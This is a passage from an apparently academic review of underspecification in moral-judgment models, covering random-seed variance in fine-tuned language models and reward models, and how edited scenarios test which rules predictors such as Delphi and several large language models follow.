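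Some spread in stress-test scores is expected, so D'Amour and colleagues check three properties of it. They compare its size with the spread in held-out accuracy or with a familiar benchmark, such as the difference between two model architectures. They also check whether held-out accuracy predicts the stress-test results. If predictors with slightly higher held-out scores also do better on the stress test, the researchers have drawn F* too widely to treat its predictors as equally accurate. Finally, they look for signs that the predictors differ systematically. On a stress test of 500 cases with scores around 75%, independent random errors alone would give the scores a standard deviation of about 1.9 percentage points, so a spread of that size could be noise.

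A study of genetic prediction in the same paper illustrates the first two checks. Many genetic variants occur together so regularly that a model can use one in place of another with little effect on its accuracy. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 linear models to predict pressure inside the eye, each using a different selection of these near-interchangeable variants. The models had similar errors on British people in the UK Biobank, the population they were trained on, but their errors varied far more on people outside that group. The rank correlation between the models' errors on the two groups was only 0.135, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 unrelated ones. Picking the best model on the British data was therefore a poor way to find one that worked well for the other group.

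A large spread is good evidence of underspecification, but a small one is only weak evidence against it, because retraining produces only some of the predictors in F*. D'Amour and colleagues describe their method as conservative for this reason. Teney and colleagues also note that different initial weights do not always produce significantly different models.

On the rearrest data, a limited search missed more than half of the ambiguity and discrepancy among competing classifiers. Marx and colleagues found 44% ambiguity and 17% discrepancy when they searched all linear classifiers within one percentage point of the best. They also fitted 1,100 linear classifiers in the usual way, varying only the settings that penalise large weights, and the competing classifiers among these showed 10% ambiguity and 7% discrepancy. No comparable exhaustive search is feasible for a network of Delphi's size,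 so the divergence researchers observe among its retrained versions is only a lower limit on what equal accuracy allows.

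## What changes when only the random seed changes

Researchers can vary the random seed in pretraining, which produces a general language model such as BERT, or in fine-tuning, which trains that model on labelled cases. The pretraining seed sets the initial weights of the whole network and sometimes also the sample of text it trains on. If researchers change one seed and nothing else, any difference in the verdicts comes from an arbitrary choice.

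The repeated runs on the tasks closest to moral judgment are the least controlled. There are better-controlled experiments on offensive language, preferences between responses, and sentence meaning.

### Repeated training on ETHICS

Karpov, Cho and colleagues (2024), in *Inducing Human-like Biases in Moral Reasoning Language Models*, fine-tuned four language models on the commonsense part of ETHICS to test whether adding brain scans of people making moral judgments would improve the models. It did not. They repeated the training many times, and the runs without brain data show roughly how much the results vary. All figures are percentages correct, and guessing gives 50%.

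| Model | Runs | Ordinary Test, mean (interval) | Best run | Hard Test, mean (interval) | Best run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 7 | 58.3 (50.0–71.0) | 71.7 | 52.3 (50.0–55.3) | 55.4 |
| BERT-large | 16 | 59.2 (43.9–78.8) | 79.3 | 52.5 (48.2–58.8) | 58.8 |
| RoBERTa-large | 18 | 79.0 (49.7–91.6) | 91.8 | 65.7 (49.8–73.8) | 74.1 |
| DeBERTa-v2-xlarge | 3 | 64.1 (49.9–90.2) | 92.3 | 59.5 (49.8–77.4) | 78.8 |

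The paper describes the intervals as two standard deviations, but they are lopsided. The interval for RoBERTa-large extends 29 points below the mean and 13 above it, so it is more likely the range containing the middle 95% of the runs.

Some of these runs learned almost nothing. The three DeBERTa runs averaged 64.1%, and the best scored 92.3%, so the other two averaged 50.0%. The 18 RoBERTa-large runs averaged 79.0%. If each had scored either 50% or about 91%, that average would mean about five had failed.

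Underspecification concerns training runs that succeed, whereas a developer would notice a score of 50% and discard the model. To look for it, one would take the RoBERTa-large runs that scored about 91% on the ordinary Test and measure the spread of their Hard Test scores. The published means and intervals mix those runs with the failures. Karpov and colleagues also do not say that the runs differed only in their seeds, and a change in the learning rate could produce the same spread.

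Large networks are known for this kind of instability. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) describes fine-tuning BERT-base and BERT-large 1,000 times each to recognise paraphrases. The standard deviation of the test-set error rate across runs was 0.80 percentage points for BERT-base and 2.24 for BERT-large. Part of that spread is sampling noise, since a run can score better if the cases it would get wrong happen not to be in the test set. Without this noise, the estimated standard deviations are 0.21 and 2.08 points. Real differences between runs therefore account for about 7% of the variance for BERT-base and 86% for BERT-large.

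Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025) fine-tuned RoBERTa-large with five random seeds on each of 13 standard language tasks and compared the runs case by case in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds*. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about short passages, the runs averaged 85.05% accuracy, with a standard deviation of about a quarter of a percentage point. Two runs gave different answers to 5.2% of the questions on average. At that accuracy, two runs that never missed the same question would have differed on 29.9%, so the runs mostly made the same mistakes.

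Some of Zhou and colleagues' figures are unusable. On the paraphrase task, they report an average accuracy of 90.34% but say that two runs were both correct on only 52.33% of the cases, which they present as a sign that similar accuracy can hide unstable predictions. Two runs with that average accuracy must both be correct on at least 80.7% of the cases, so one of the two figures is wrong.

The BoolQ result suggests that successful RoBERTa-large runs might disagree on a few per cent of ordinary ETHICS cases. We can't use it to estimate disagreement on unfamiliar cases, because all of these tests used cases from the same source as the training data. Karpov and colleagues released their code, but they do not mention releasing trained models or individual verdicts in their paper. A matched comparison would therefore require retraining the models, saving every verdict and keeping only the runs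 with nearly equal accuracy.

### Toxicity classifiers

Classifiers that detect toxic comments judge whether a text is rude, disrespectful or likely to drive people out of a conversation, which is close to a moral judgment. The Norm Bank contains similar judgments, taken from the Social Bias Inference Corpus. In *Your fairness may vary*, Baldini, Wei and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned 14 language models with between 12 and 400 million weights on two toxicity datasets, Jigsaw (comments on news articles) and HateXplain (posts from Twitter and a similar site).

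They varied the fine-tuning seed and compared two measures. Balanced accuracy is the mean of the accuracy on toxic texts and the accuracy on harmless ones. They chose it because a classifier that calls every Jigsaw comment harmless already has an ordinary accuracy of about 92%. The other measure, equalized odds, compares texts that mention a sensitive topic such as religion with texts that do not:

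EO = max(|TPR₁ − TPR₀|, |FPR₁ − FPR₀|).

TPR is the share of toxic texts that the classifier flags, and FPR is the share of harmless texts it flags. The subscripts 1 and 0 stand for texts with and without a mention of the topic. A value of 0 means the classifier treats the two groups alike.

For DeBERTa-large on HateXplain, balanced accuracy stayed between 0.79 and 0.80 across seeds, while the equalized odds for religion ranged from 0.11 to 0.30. Several other models had a spread of 0.15 or more. On Jigsaw the spread was at most about 0.05.

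Equalized odds measures errors against human labels, but its range across runs also implies a minimum level of disagreement between the classifiers. In the run with a value of 0.30, the two groups differ by 30 points in one of the rates, say the share of harmless texts flagged, while in the run with 0.11 they differ by at most 11 points in that rate. The gap between the groups therefore changes by at least 19 points, so the rate for at least one group changes by 9.5 points or more. This means the two classifiers give different verdicts on at least 9.5% of the texts used to calculate that group's rate, for example the harmless posts that mention religion. The share could be much higher, because changes in opposite directions cancel out in a rate.

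One possible explanation is that many posts about religion in such a dataset are hateful. A classifier could then treat religious words as a sign of toxicity or rely on other signs instead, with little effect on its overall accuracy. Baldini and colleagues did not test this. HateXplain is also much smaller than Jigsaw, which they suggest makes training less stable.

### Reward models

In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) varied both the pretraining and fine-tuning seeds of reward models. They pretrained Google's T5 language model from scratch five times at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion weights) and fine-tuned each pretrained model five times per task, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. Two of the tasks used human preferences as training data, one between pairs of summaries of a Reddit post and the other between pairs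 of replies from an assistant. The third task was to judge whether a summary was consistent with its source.

The 25 models had similar held-out accuracy. At the largest size, they predicted on average 71.4% of the preferences between summaries and 69.2% of those between replies, with standard deviations of 0.8 and 0.6 points. Across all tasks and sizes, the standard deviation was between 0.3 and 1.2 points.

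Eisenstein and colleagues then had a language model write 16 responses to each prompt and noted which one each reward model scored highest. Two reward models with different pretraining seeds ranked different responses first more than half the time, for both summaries and replies, at every model size. Random choices would differ 94% of the time, so the models still agreed far more often than chance. Several good responses may also have almost equal scores, in which case a small difference in scoring can change which one ranks first.

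A second measurement shows that near-ties aren't the whole explanation. Eisenstein and colleagues took the response that one reward model had ranked first out of 16 and scored it with the others. Some drop in score is expected, because the top-ranked response is likely to be one that the first model overrates. But the drop was significantly larger for reward models with a different pretraining seed than for those with the same one, and a difference remained at the largest model size.

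The disagreement also grew as the responses moved away from the training data. Eisenstein and colleagues trained a language model to write summaries that one reward model would score highly, and periodically compared how pairs of reward models ranked its output. The rank correlation fell during training, most of all when the language model was free to move far from its original behaviour. This is better evidence of underspecification than the choices among 16 responses, because it compares the same reward models on summaries closer to and further from the training data. Two reward models with 71.4% accuracy could already disagree on as many as 57% of the held-out pairs, and the published accuracies do not show how often they did, so the different choices among 16 responses might reflect disagreement that was already present on familiar data.

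The pretraining seed probably matters more because pretraining determines most of the features a reward model can use. Two fine-tuning runs from the same pretrained network start with identical weights except in the final layer, and the models for assistant replies had only about 22,000 preference pairs to change those weights. Such runs are likely to extend the preferences to new responses in similar ways and share many errors. A separately pretrained network may represent the same text with different features, and the preferences can fit either set. However, pretraining stopped before the network had gone through the whole corpus, so each pretraining seed also selected a different sample of text, which may account for some of the effect.

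Differences in raw scores are harder to interpret. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, trained ten reward models from Google's two-billion-parameter Gemma with the same data and settings, and found that they gave widely different scores to one factual answer about the creators of Superman. A standard reward model is trained only on differences between scores, so adding the same constant to every score for a prompt does not affect its loss. Ten models could therefore score one answer differently and still rank all the possible answers identically. Eisenstein and colleagues made scores from different models comparable by adding a penalty that pushes the sum of each pair's two scores towards zero.

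These preferences are about the quality of summaries and the helpfulness of replies, not about right and wrong. But the loss function is the same as the one for the utilitarian part of ETHICS, so researchers could repeat the experiment there with few changes.

### Stereotypes and sentence structure

In an earlier experiment, D'Amour and colleagues also varied both seeds but kept the pretraining corpus fixed. They pretrained BERT-large five times and fine-tuned each version 20 times for each of several tasks, which gave 100 predictors per task. Accuracy ranged only from 96.0% to 96.5% on one task, in which the predictor has to work out which of two people a pronoun refers to.

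For the stress test, D'Amour and colleagues used sentences in which the context makes clear whom the pronoun refers to and one of the two people is identified by a profession. They measured how much the pronoun's gender changed the probability of choosing that person, then correlated those changes with the share of women in each profession in the United States. The correlation was 0.26 for one predictor and 0.51 for another. In a second task, rating how similar two sentences are, the correlations ran from about 0.3 to 0.7, although all 100 predictors matched human ratings about equally well. Accuracy was only weakly related to reliance on gender, with a rank correlation of 0.08 in the pronoun task and 0.21 in the similarity task.

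The pretraining seed had a marked effect here too. D'Amour and colleagues calculated an F statistic, which compares the variation between pretrained versions with the variation among fine-tunings of the same version. It would be close to 1 if the pretraining seed made no difference. For reliance on gender, it was 7.9 in the pronoun task and 9.7 in the similarity task. They warn against treating these values as formal significance tests, but both are well above 1. Because all five versions used the same corpus, this result makes it less likely that the effect in Eisenstein and colleagues' reward models came only from differences in the text.

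The fine-tuning seed can have a large effect by itself. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned BERT-base 100 times to decide whether one sentence follows from another. Every run started from the same pretrained network, and only the initial weights of the classifier and the order of the training examples differed. Accuracy on 9,815 held-out cases ranged from 83.6% to 84.8%. On average, two runs gave the same answer in 93.1% of these cases. All 100 runs got the same 6,526 cases right and the same 526 wrong.

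The stress test used pairs of sentences on which a shortcut fails. One shortcut is to assume that a sentence implies any other sentence made up of the same words, so that "the doctor visited the lawyer" would imply "the lawyer visited the doctor". On such swaps of subject and object, the least accurate of the 100 runs scored 0% and the most accurate scored 66.2%. The correct answer is always that the second sentence does not follow, so the run that scored 0% applied the shortcut every time and disagreed with the most accurate run on 66.2% of the swaps. A typical pair of runs would differ less.

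The runs varied this much in only one of the stress test's six main categories, where sentences share their words but differ in structure. Performance in the other five was reasonably consistent. One would expect this pattern if the training data left open whether to rely on words or on structure. Later work supports this reading. According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), Juneja and colleagues found that the runs that used sentence structure and the runs that used the shortcut lie in separate basins, which are regions of weight settings with low loss, divided by a barrier of higher loss. The seed thus seems to select one of two strategies, not just add noise to a single one.

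D'Amour and colleagues repeated this test with their 100 versions of BERT-large and added about a dozen others, such as tests on sentences with spelling mistakes or irrelevant phrases. Scores on the stress tests were mostly weakly correlated, so a seed that gave good results on one test was often unremarkable on another, and a developer could not solve the problem by finding one good seed.

Moral verdicts also depend on sentence structure. "I comforted the boy my brother hit" and "I hit the boy my brother comforted" contain the same words, but only the second describes the narrator doing something wrong. A moral judgment predictor built on BERT could make the same kind of mistake as McCoy and colleagues' models. Whether it does would depend on how many such pairs its training data contain.

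### Seeds in larger models

There is less evidence for larger models, partly because each run takes more computing power. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) fine-tuned two models with three seeds each: OLMo-7B, an open model with seven billion weights, and T5-11B, the model Delphi descends from. To reduce the computing power needed, they used LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. They measured 32 cognitive biases, such as the tendency to choose a higher number after seeing a high number in the question. Each score compares a model's average answers with and without the biasing element, on a scale from −1 to 1.

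The seed had a moderate effect. On average, bias scores varied slightly more across seeds than scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Some biases were near zero with one seed and much stronger with another, while others hardly changed. With only three seeds, an estimate of the spread for any single bias is rough. The scores are also averages over many questions, up to 1,000 for one bias, so two models with similar scores can still answer many of the questions differently.

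Itzhak and colleagues also swapped the two models' fine-tuning datasets and found that bias patterns grouped more by pretrained model than by dataset. The groups overlapped a good deal. Grouping by pretrained model had a silhouette score of 0.104 and grouping by dataset 0.028, where 1 means clearly separate groups and 0 means no separation. The result agrees with Eisenstein and colleagues' finding that pretraining matters more than fine-tuning, but it does not isolate the effect of the seed, because OLMo-7B and T5-11B also differ in size, architecture and training text. Comparisons between commercial language models have the same limitation, and pretraining one of those models again with a new seed would cost far more than any experiment described here.

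### The missing experiment on moral verdicts

No published study seems to apply the full protocol for detecting underspecification to moral judgments, although a recent one may exist. The materials for such a study are available. Eisenstein and colleagues released all 15 of their pretrained T5 networks, five at each size. The middle size, T5-large, is big enough to learn the Norm Bank well. Jiang and colleagues built a version of Delphi from T5-large and report that it agrees with the stored labels 80.0% of the time on three classes, 91.5% on two and 97.4% on yes/no statements. The full Delphi, which has about 14 times as many weights, scores at most two points higher on each.

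A researcher could fine-tune each of the five T5-large networks on the Norm Bank with five seeds, giving 25 predictors and 300 pairs, 50 of which would share a pretraining seed. The researcher would exclude failed runs under a rule fixed before anyone looked at the stress test. The remaining predictors should have held-out accuracies within perhaps half a point of each other. The researcher would then collect their verdicts on held-out Norm Bank cases and on the stress test, a set of new scenarios that separate features which usually occur together, such as harm and rule-breaking. A new panel of people would label these scenarios so that the researcher could report errors and divergences between predictors separately.

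Suppose that two predictors disagreed on 2% of the held-out yes/no statements and on 25% of the new ones. The increase would be evidence of underspecification, but it would not yet show that the predictors followed different rules. The new scenarios might simply be difficult, with most outputs close to 0.5, where a tiny difference changes the verdict. Three further measurements would help:

- The share of cases on which one predictor gives "wrong" a probability above 0.9 and another gives it a probability below 0.1. Disagreements of this kind do not depend on the threshold.
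- The rate of disagreement on scenarios that are equally unfamiliar but in which harm and rule-breaking still occur together. If the predictors disagree just as often there, unfamiliarity is a better explanation than a difference in rules.
- The consistency of each predictor. One that follows the rule-breaking rule should condemn nearly all the harmless violations, much as some of McCoy and colleagues' models accepted nearly every swapped sentence. Random errors would be scattered across the scenarios.

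Most researchers can only fine-tune a single public network several times, so the comparison between the 50 pairs that share a pretraining seed and the 250 that do not would matter for how they test existing predictors. If disagreement about moral cases were much higher among the 250 pairs, as it was for the reward models, repeated fine-tuning of one network would understate how much moral verdicts depend on arbitrary choices in training.

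## How edited scenarios show which rule a predictor follows

A contrastive test can show which of two rules a predictor's behavior matches if the rules give opposite verdicts on the edited scenario. For example, one rule might be that reading private papers without permission is wrong, and the other that any act that upsets someone is wrong.

| Version | Privacy rule | Upset rule |
|---|---|---|
| I read my sister's diary, and she was upset. | wrong | wrong |
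| I read my sister's diary, and she never found out. | wrong | okay |
| My sister asked me to read her diary, and my comments upset her. | okay | wrong |
| I read my cousin's diary, and she was upset. | wrong | wrong |

If a predictor answers "wrong" for the version where the sister never finds out and "okay" for the version where she asked, its answers fit the privacy rule. They also fit a rule that returns "okay" whenever the word "asked" appears. Researchers therefore have to make the same kind of edit to many scenarios, in different words, before attributing a rule to the predictor.

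Some comparisons don't distinguish between the rules in question. Jiang and colleagues report that Delphi rates running over one person to save four as more acceptable than running over four to save one. Fraser, Kiritchenko and Balkır (2022) point out in *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?* that a utilitarian and someone who thinks killing is always wrong could both agree with that ranking. They would disagree about whether running over the one person is acceptable at all.

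Researchers need edits that should change the verdict, to test whether a predictor responds to relevant facts, and edits that should not, to test whether irrelevant facts affect it. A predictor that ignored every edit would score perfectly on changes of name or weather but fail whenever an edit made a wrong act innocent. With two possible verdicts, it would score 0% on these label-changing edits if it had judged all the originals correctly. A predictor that judged the originals correctly but scored 50% on these edits would have changed its verdict about half the time.

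*Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?* (2026) combines the two kinds of edit. It uses 1,008 cases from the justice part of ETHICS, grouped into contrast sets of four claims, some reasonable and some not. It adds the same emotions to all four claims in a set. A "contrast flip" occurs when the emotions make the unreasonable claims rate higher than the reasonable ones. Ratings can change without counting as a flip if the reasonable claims still rate higher.

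### Delphi on actions with added context

Jiang and colleagues illustrate Delphi's abilities with edits of this kind. Delphi's verdict on killing a bear is "wrong". It changes to "okay" if the purpose is to save a child, but not if it is to please a child. Exploding a nuclear bomb to save a child is also "wrong". These verdicts rule out a blanket ban on killing and a rule that permits anything done for a child. They fit a rule that a good enough reason can justify a limited harm, but they also fit a cruder rule in which the word "save" improves the verdict and "nuclear bomb" worsens it. Testing "killing a child to save a bear" would help to distinguish these two rules, because it has the same words as "killing a bear to save a child" with the child and the bear swapped.

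Jiang and colleagues ran a more systematic test on 259 situations, varying the complexity of the added context. They reasoned that killing is easy to judge, whereas killing a mosquito may be defensible. Delphi outperformed GPT-3, which supports the claim that Delphi takes some account of context, but an average over 259 situations does not identify the rule behind its verdicts. GPT-3 was also less accurate on ordinary Norm Bank cases, so the test did not compare equally accurate predictors.

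In the group's test for bias, adding the single word "should" before "have the right" also led Delphi to reject fewer statements about human rights.

### Questionnaires and critiques

To find out which general principles Delphi had learned from individual cases, Fraser and colleagues adapted three questionnaires that psychologists use to study people's moral outlooks and entered the statements through Delphi's public website. In an initial trial of one questionnaire, Delphi agreed with every statement and with rephrasings of them, and disagreed with almost all direct negations. For example, it agreed with "I am proud of my country's history" and rejected "I am not proud of my country's history". A predictor that agreed with any confident statement and rejected those containing "not" would give the same answers.

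To get more informative answers, Fraser and colleagues added milder opposites such as "I am rarely proud of my country's history". They found that Delphi almost always accepted a statement that began with "sometimes" if it accepted the unqualified one. It apparently treated "sometimes" as compatible with "always", whereas people usually take it to mean "not always".

The results broadly matched what the researchers expected of young, English-speaking North Americans. Delphi gave most weight to personal autonomy, then to religious and purity-related concerns, then to community. On a second questionnaire, care and fairness ranked highest and loyalty to one's group lowest. Part of this ranking depends on how Delphi handles "rarely" and "sometimes", so it may reflect difficulty with these words.

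The third questionnaire measures two parts of utilitarian thinking. Delphi agreed with every scenario in which everyone's welfare counts equally, and with none in which someone causes harm for a greater good. The second result suggests a firm rule against sacrificing some people for others, but Delphi's wrong answer to "mass genocide for greater good" suggests that it does not follow such a rule consistently. The two observations may not conflict, however, because the developers updated the public version after its release and each observation may come from a different version.

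Fraser and colleagues argue that a model that generalises to new situations must have learned some general principles. Such a model must have learned some regularities, but these need not resemble anything in a moral questionnaire. Agreeing with a general statement also doesn't show that a predictor applies it to particular cases. Delphi's training data, the Norm Bank, consists mostly of judgments on particular acts, and Delphi may have learned to respond to abstract statements separately from how it judges those acts.

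Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022), in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, object to the whole project of predicting moral judgments from short texts. Several of their points make it harder to infer a rule from a verdict:

- The text can be ambiguous. Delphi ranks "stabbing someone with a cheeseburger" as more acceptable than "stabbing someone over a cheeseburger". The phrase may describe the weapon, or it may describe a victim who is holding a cheeseburger. On that second reading, it is unclear why the stabbing should be more acceptable.
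- Many verdicts are not about morality. Delphi's answer to drinking soy milk despite an allergy is "it's bad", and its answer is "you shouldn't" both for a Mormon drinking coffee and for a pregnant woman doing so. A predictor could be tracking whatever people would warn against, whether it is unhealthy, forbidden by a religion or wrong.
- The descriptions lack context, and nobody can say in advance which context a moral decision needs. It is also unclear what a representative sample of moral situations would be.

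One useful edit, based on the soy milk problem, is to change who drinks the milk. Serving soy milk to a guest who is allergic to it wrongs the guest, while drinking it despite one's own allergy is mostly imprudent. If a predictor outputs "it's bad" for both, its answers don't show that it distinguishes wronging someone else from being imprudent.

Talat and colleagues also reject the claim that Delphi only describes what people think. They think a system that outputs moral judgments unavoidably prescribes how people should act, and that an average of people's opinions cannot replace the debate through which societies revise their norms. They therefore consider such models unsafe, however accurate they are.

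Delphi's developers responded to early public criticism by labelling the website more clearly as a research demonstration and updating the system to prevent racist and sexist verdicts. They also published a follow-up article that listed, among its open questions, which moral principles AI systems implicitly learn. In the 2025 journal version, Jiang and colleagues defend the mixture of judgments in the Norm Bank by citing psychologists who find no coherent boundary between moral norms and social conventions. They also argue that learning from many people's judgments leaves less room for the researchers' own values than writing rules would, though they concede that complete neutrality may be impossible. Their defense of mixing judgments is reasonable if the aim is to predict what people disapprove of, but it does not help someone who wants to know whether Delphi has a concept of moral wrongness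 in particular, because mixed labels cannot separate that concept from general disapproval.

### Small edits to Moral Stories

*Moral Stories* (Emelin, Le Bras and colleagues, 2020) contains items that are easy to edit because they have separate parts. Each item states a norm, a situation and a character's intention, then gives a moral action and an immoral action, each with a likely consequence. Emelin and colleagues reached 99.8% accuracy with a classifier that takes the norm, the situation, the intention and one of the two actions with its consequence, and predicts whether that action is moral.

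Fitzgerald (2024), in *Some Issues in Predictive Ethics Modeling*, trained a similar RoBERTa-based classifier that got 99.55% of 2,000 original test cases right. He then edited the first 333 stories in several ways, with some edits changing only three to five words.

| Edit | Correct label | Cases | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different or reversed norm | unchanged | 333 | 98.2% |
| Swapped genders or names | unchanged | 324 | 100% |
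| Wording that states the wrong verdict | unchanged | 227 | 77.1% |
| Wording that implies the wrong verdict | unchanged | 101 | 59.4% |
| Changed facts, all types | reversed | 188 | 51.6% |
| – setting | reversed | 35 | 71.4% |
| – behaviour | reversed | 107 | 51.4% |
| – object | reversed | 23 | 26.1% |

In one edit to an object, a child gives her classmates candy cigarettes instead of real ones. In an edit to behaviour, a stressed mother still takes a few days at the beach, but now leaves her newborn alone in its crib. The classifier changed its verdict on roughly half of the factual edits. It did so for only six of the 23 edits to objects, which is consistent with a predictor that relies more on a story's general topic than on its details. With so few cases, the margin of error for that rate is about 18 percentage points.

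Misleading wording tests whether a predictor's verdict depends on the act or on how the act is described. Fitzgerald's example is "Sam behaves morally by shooting the man who took his parking space". The classifier followed such false descriptions in about 23% of cases. It did worse when the wording only implied a verdict, but some of those edits arguably changed the facts, which Fitzgerald suggests may explain the lower score. One edit added "threateningly" to a scenario in which a man puts out a hand for a cat to sniff.

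Fitzgerald counts the classifier's near-perfect score on changed norms as a success, because he thinks a misleading norm should not alter the verdict on an action. But Emelin and colleagues define the moral action as the one that follows the stated norm. If an edit replaces "it is good to confess your feelings" with a norm against doing so, their definition would reverse the label, and the classifier's unchanged verdict would be an error. Under either interpretation, the test shows that the classifier hardly uses the norm when it also has the action and its consequence.

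Fitzgerald reports an average accuracy of 83.7% and writes that this excludes the easy edits to norms and names. But the figures in his table average 83.7% only if those edits are included. The average for misleading wording and changed facts alone is about 64%.

These results come from a small project that Fitzgerald did in four weeks for a course on AI alignment. He chose the edits and labels himself, and some of the labels are disputable. In one story, George calls an ambulance for a minor cut. The edit makes the nail that cut him rusty, and the label changes from immoral to moral. Many people would probably still tell George to see a doctor without calling an ambulance. The low scores therefore reflect both the classifier's mistakes and labels that other people might reject.

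### Rewriting everyday conflicts

A much larger test comes from van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*. They collected 2,939 posts from early 2025 on the Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash then produced nearly 30,000 edited versions in three families:

- Surface edits removed a sentence, added an irrelevant one or changed a trivial detail such as the weather.
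- Viewpoint edits retold the story in the third person, or kept the first person but removed the forum's slang.
- Persuasion edits added a sentence that favoured or blamed the narrator, such as "Most people I talked to say I overreacted".

Two reviewers checked 100 edited posts and agreed that all preserved the central conflict, though one noted unintended changes in 19 posts and the other in eight. Four language models, all since replaced by newer versions, then assigned fault to the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one, or asked for more information. In the study, a verdict counts as a flip if it differs from the model's majority verdict in three runs on the original post. The last column of the table gives the share of original posts on which those three runs did not all agree.

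| Model | Surface | Viewpoint | Persuasion | Runs on the original disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 7.3% | 17.2% | 12.1% | 3.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 7.1% | 22.8% | 10.7% | 6.2% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 8.2% | 27.0% | 10.6% | 13.4% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 7.6% | 30.2% | 10.0% | 9.8% |
| Average | 7.5% | 24.3% | 10.8% | 8.3% |

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that surface edits have little effect beyond the models' ordinary randomness. Their comparison overstates that randomness, because three runs have more chances to disagree than one run has to depart from the majority. If each run departs from the usual verdict with a small probability q, three runs will disagree about 3q of the time, but a single new run will flip only about q of the time. For posts that waver between two verdicts, GPT-4.1's 3.9% disagreement rate across three runs implies that chance alone would flip between 1.3% and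 2.6% of its verdicts. Its flip rate after surface edits was 7.3%, well above that range, so the edits probably do affect it. DeepSeek's 8.2% flip rate could be due to chance.

Viewpoint edits had a larger effect, flipping 27.3% of verdicts for third-person versions and 21.3% for first-person ones. The models' verdicts may depend partly on who is telling the story. However, the study's prompts for the rewritten posts also used different questions and answer labels, such as "at fault" instead of the forum's own terms, and these changes may have caused some of the flips.

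In a separate test on 100 unedited posts, only the instructions changed. Requiring models to explain themselves before giving a verdict changed 22.8% of verdicts, and moving the same instructions to a different part of the prompt changed 22.5%. These rates are not directly comparable with those in the table because the posts included equal numbers from four verdict categories, two of which are rare and unstable in the full collection.

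Persuasion edits give better evidence about the cues a model uses because they shift verdicts in a particular direction. In one post, a man questions his girlfriend's choice to drink caffeinated tea, which makes her anxious. Three of the four models at first blamed no one. When an edit replaced the man's closing question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here", three of the four blamed him. A rule based only on what he did would have given the same verdict both times. Across all posts, such self-justification raised the share of verdicts against the narrator by 1.9 percentage points. This shift isn't clearly a mistake, though, since a lack of self-doubt can be evidence about how someone treats other people.

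### Uncertainty and flips

A flip may show only that a model was undecided. To measure this, van Nuenen and Sachdeva had each model judge 200 original posts 15 times and calculated the normalised entropy of its verdicts:

NE = −(1 / log 5) Σ pₖ log pₖ,

where pₖ is the share of runs that gave verdict k. The value is 0 if all runs agree and 1 if the five possible verdicts are equally common. A split of ten runs to five gives about 0.40.

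They used one run as the reference for counting flips and the other 14 to calculate entropy, so that the same run could not affect both. Across the four models, the correlation between a model's entropy and its flip rate on a post ranged from 0.23 for GPT-4.1 to 0.49 for DeepSeek. The abstract gives a higher range, 0.37 to 0.71, but the lower figures come from the safer procedure. In a fitted model, the chance of a flip rose from 15–25% at an entropy of 0.05 to 35–55% at 0.4. Uncertainty therefore helps to predict flips but leaves most of the variation unexplained, since even a correlation of 0.49 accounts for only about a quarter of it.

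Verdicts that blamed everyone or no one flipped most often, and verdicts against the other party flipped least often. The published rates for these verdicts are too high to average to the overall flip rate of 12.4%, so the ranking is more reliable than the rates. *Bad company corrupts good morals* (2026) reports a similar pattern when language models read a narrative before making moral judgments. Their verdicts on ambiguous cases became less reliable, while verdicts on physical harm and plain dishonesty stayed comparatively stable in most models.

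When an edit changes a predictor's verdict on an ambiguous scenario, the change is weak evidence about the predictor's rule, because even an irrelevant sentence can shift the verdict in either direction. The evidence is stronger when the predictor switches from one verdict to the opposite with high confidence both before and after the edit, or when the same edit shifts the verdicts on many scenarios in the same direction.

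### People and wording

People's moral judgments also depend on presentation. Talat and colleagues cite an experiment in which participants chose different solutions to moral dilemmas when they acted them out in virtual reality than when they read them as text. A model that flips its verdict on 24% of viewpoint edits would be far more sensitive than people if they flipped on 2%, but only slightly more sensitive if they flipped on 20%. Neither Fitzgerald nor van Nuenen and Sachdeva report human verdicts on both the original and the edited versions, so their figures can't show whether the models are unusually sensitive compared with people.

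*Procedural dilemma generation for evaluating moral reasoning in humans and language models* (Fränken, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) directly compared how people and models respond to changes in a dilemma's structure. It varied whether a harm was a necessary means to a good end or a side effect, whether it was avoidable, and whether it came from an action or an omission. People, GPT-4 and Claude 2 all judged the act less permissible when the harm was a means and when it was avoidable. Whether the harm came from an action or an omission had no clear effect. The models thus responded to some of the same features as people, but this does not show whether they are more easily swayed by wording than people are.

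### When edits reveal underspecification

Most of these results describe the errors or instability of a single predictor. They would be evidence of underspecification only if equally accurate predictors responded differently to the same edit, as McCoy and colleagues' retrained models did.

Fitzgerald tested one classifier, and Fraser and colleagues tested one version of Delphi. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva's study comes closer to a test of underspecification because four models judged the same edits. Under the edits, GPT-4.1 moved towards blaming the other party, while DeepSeek moved towards blaming everyone. Among the verdicts that changed, only 28% of GPT-4.1's switched whether the narrator was to blame, compared with 78% of Qwen's. But the study does not match the models for accuracy, and they come from four companies with different training pipelines.

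Nor did the edits drive the models apart overall. The average agreement between pairs of models, which already disagreed on many unedited posts, rose by 0.6 percentage points. It fell by 0.8 points for third-person versions and rose by 3.0 for first-person ones. An average of this kind can hide new divergences, because an edit may end a disagreement on one post and start one on another. A better measure for two predictors f and g and an edit e would be

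P(f(e(x)) ≠ g(e(x)) | f(x) = g(x)),

the share of posts on which they diverge after the edit, among those on which they agreed before. For models whose answers vary from run to run, researchers would compare it with the rate at which such divergences appear when both models judge the unedited post again.

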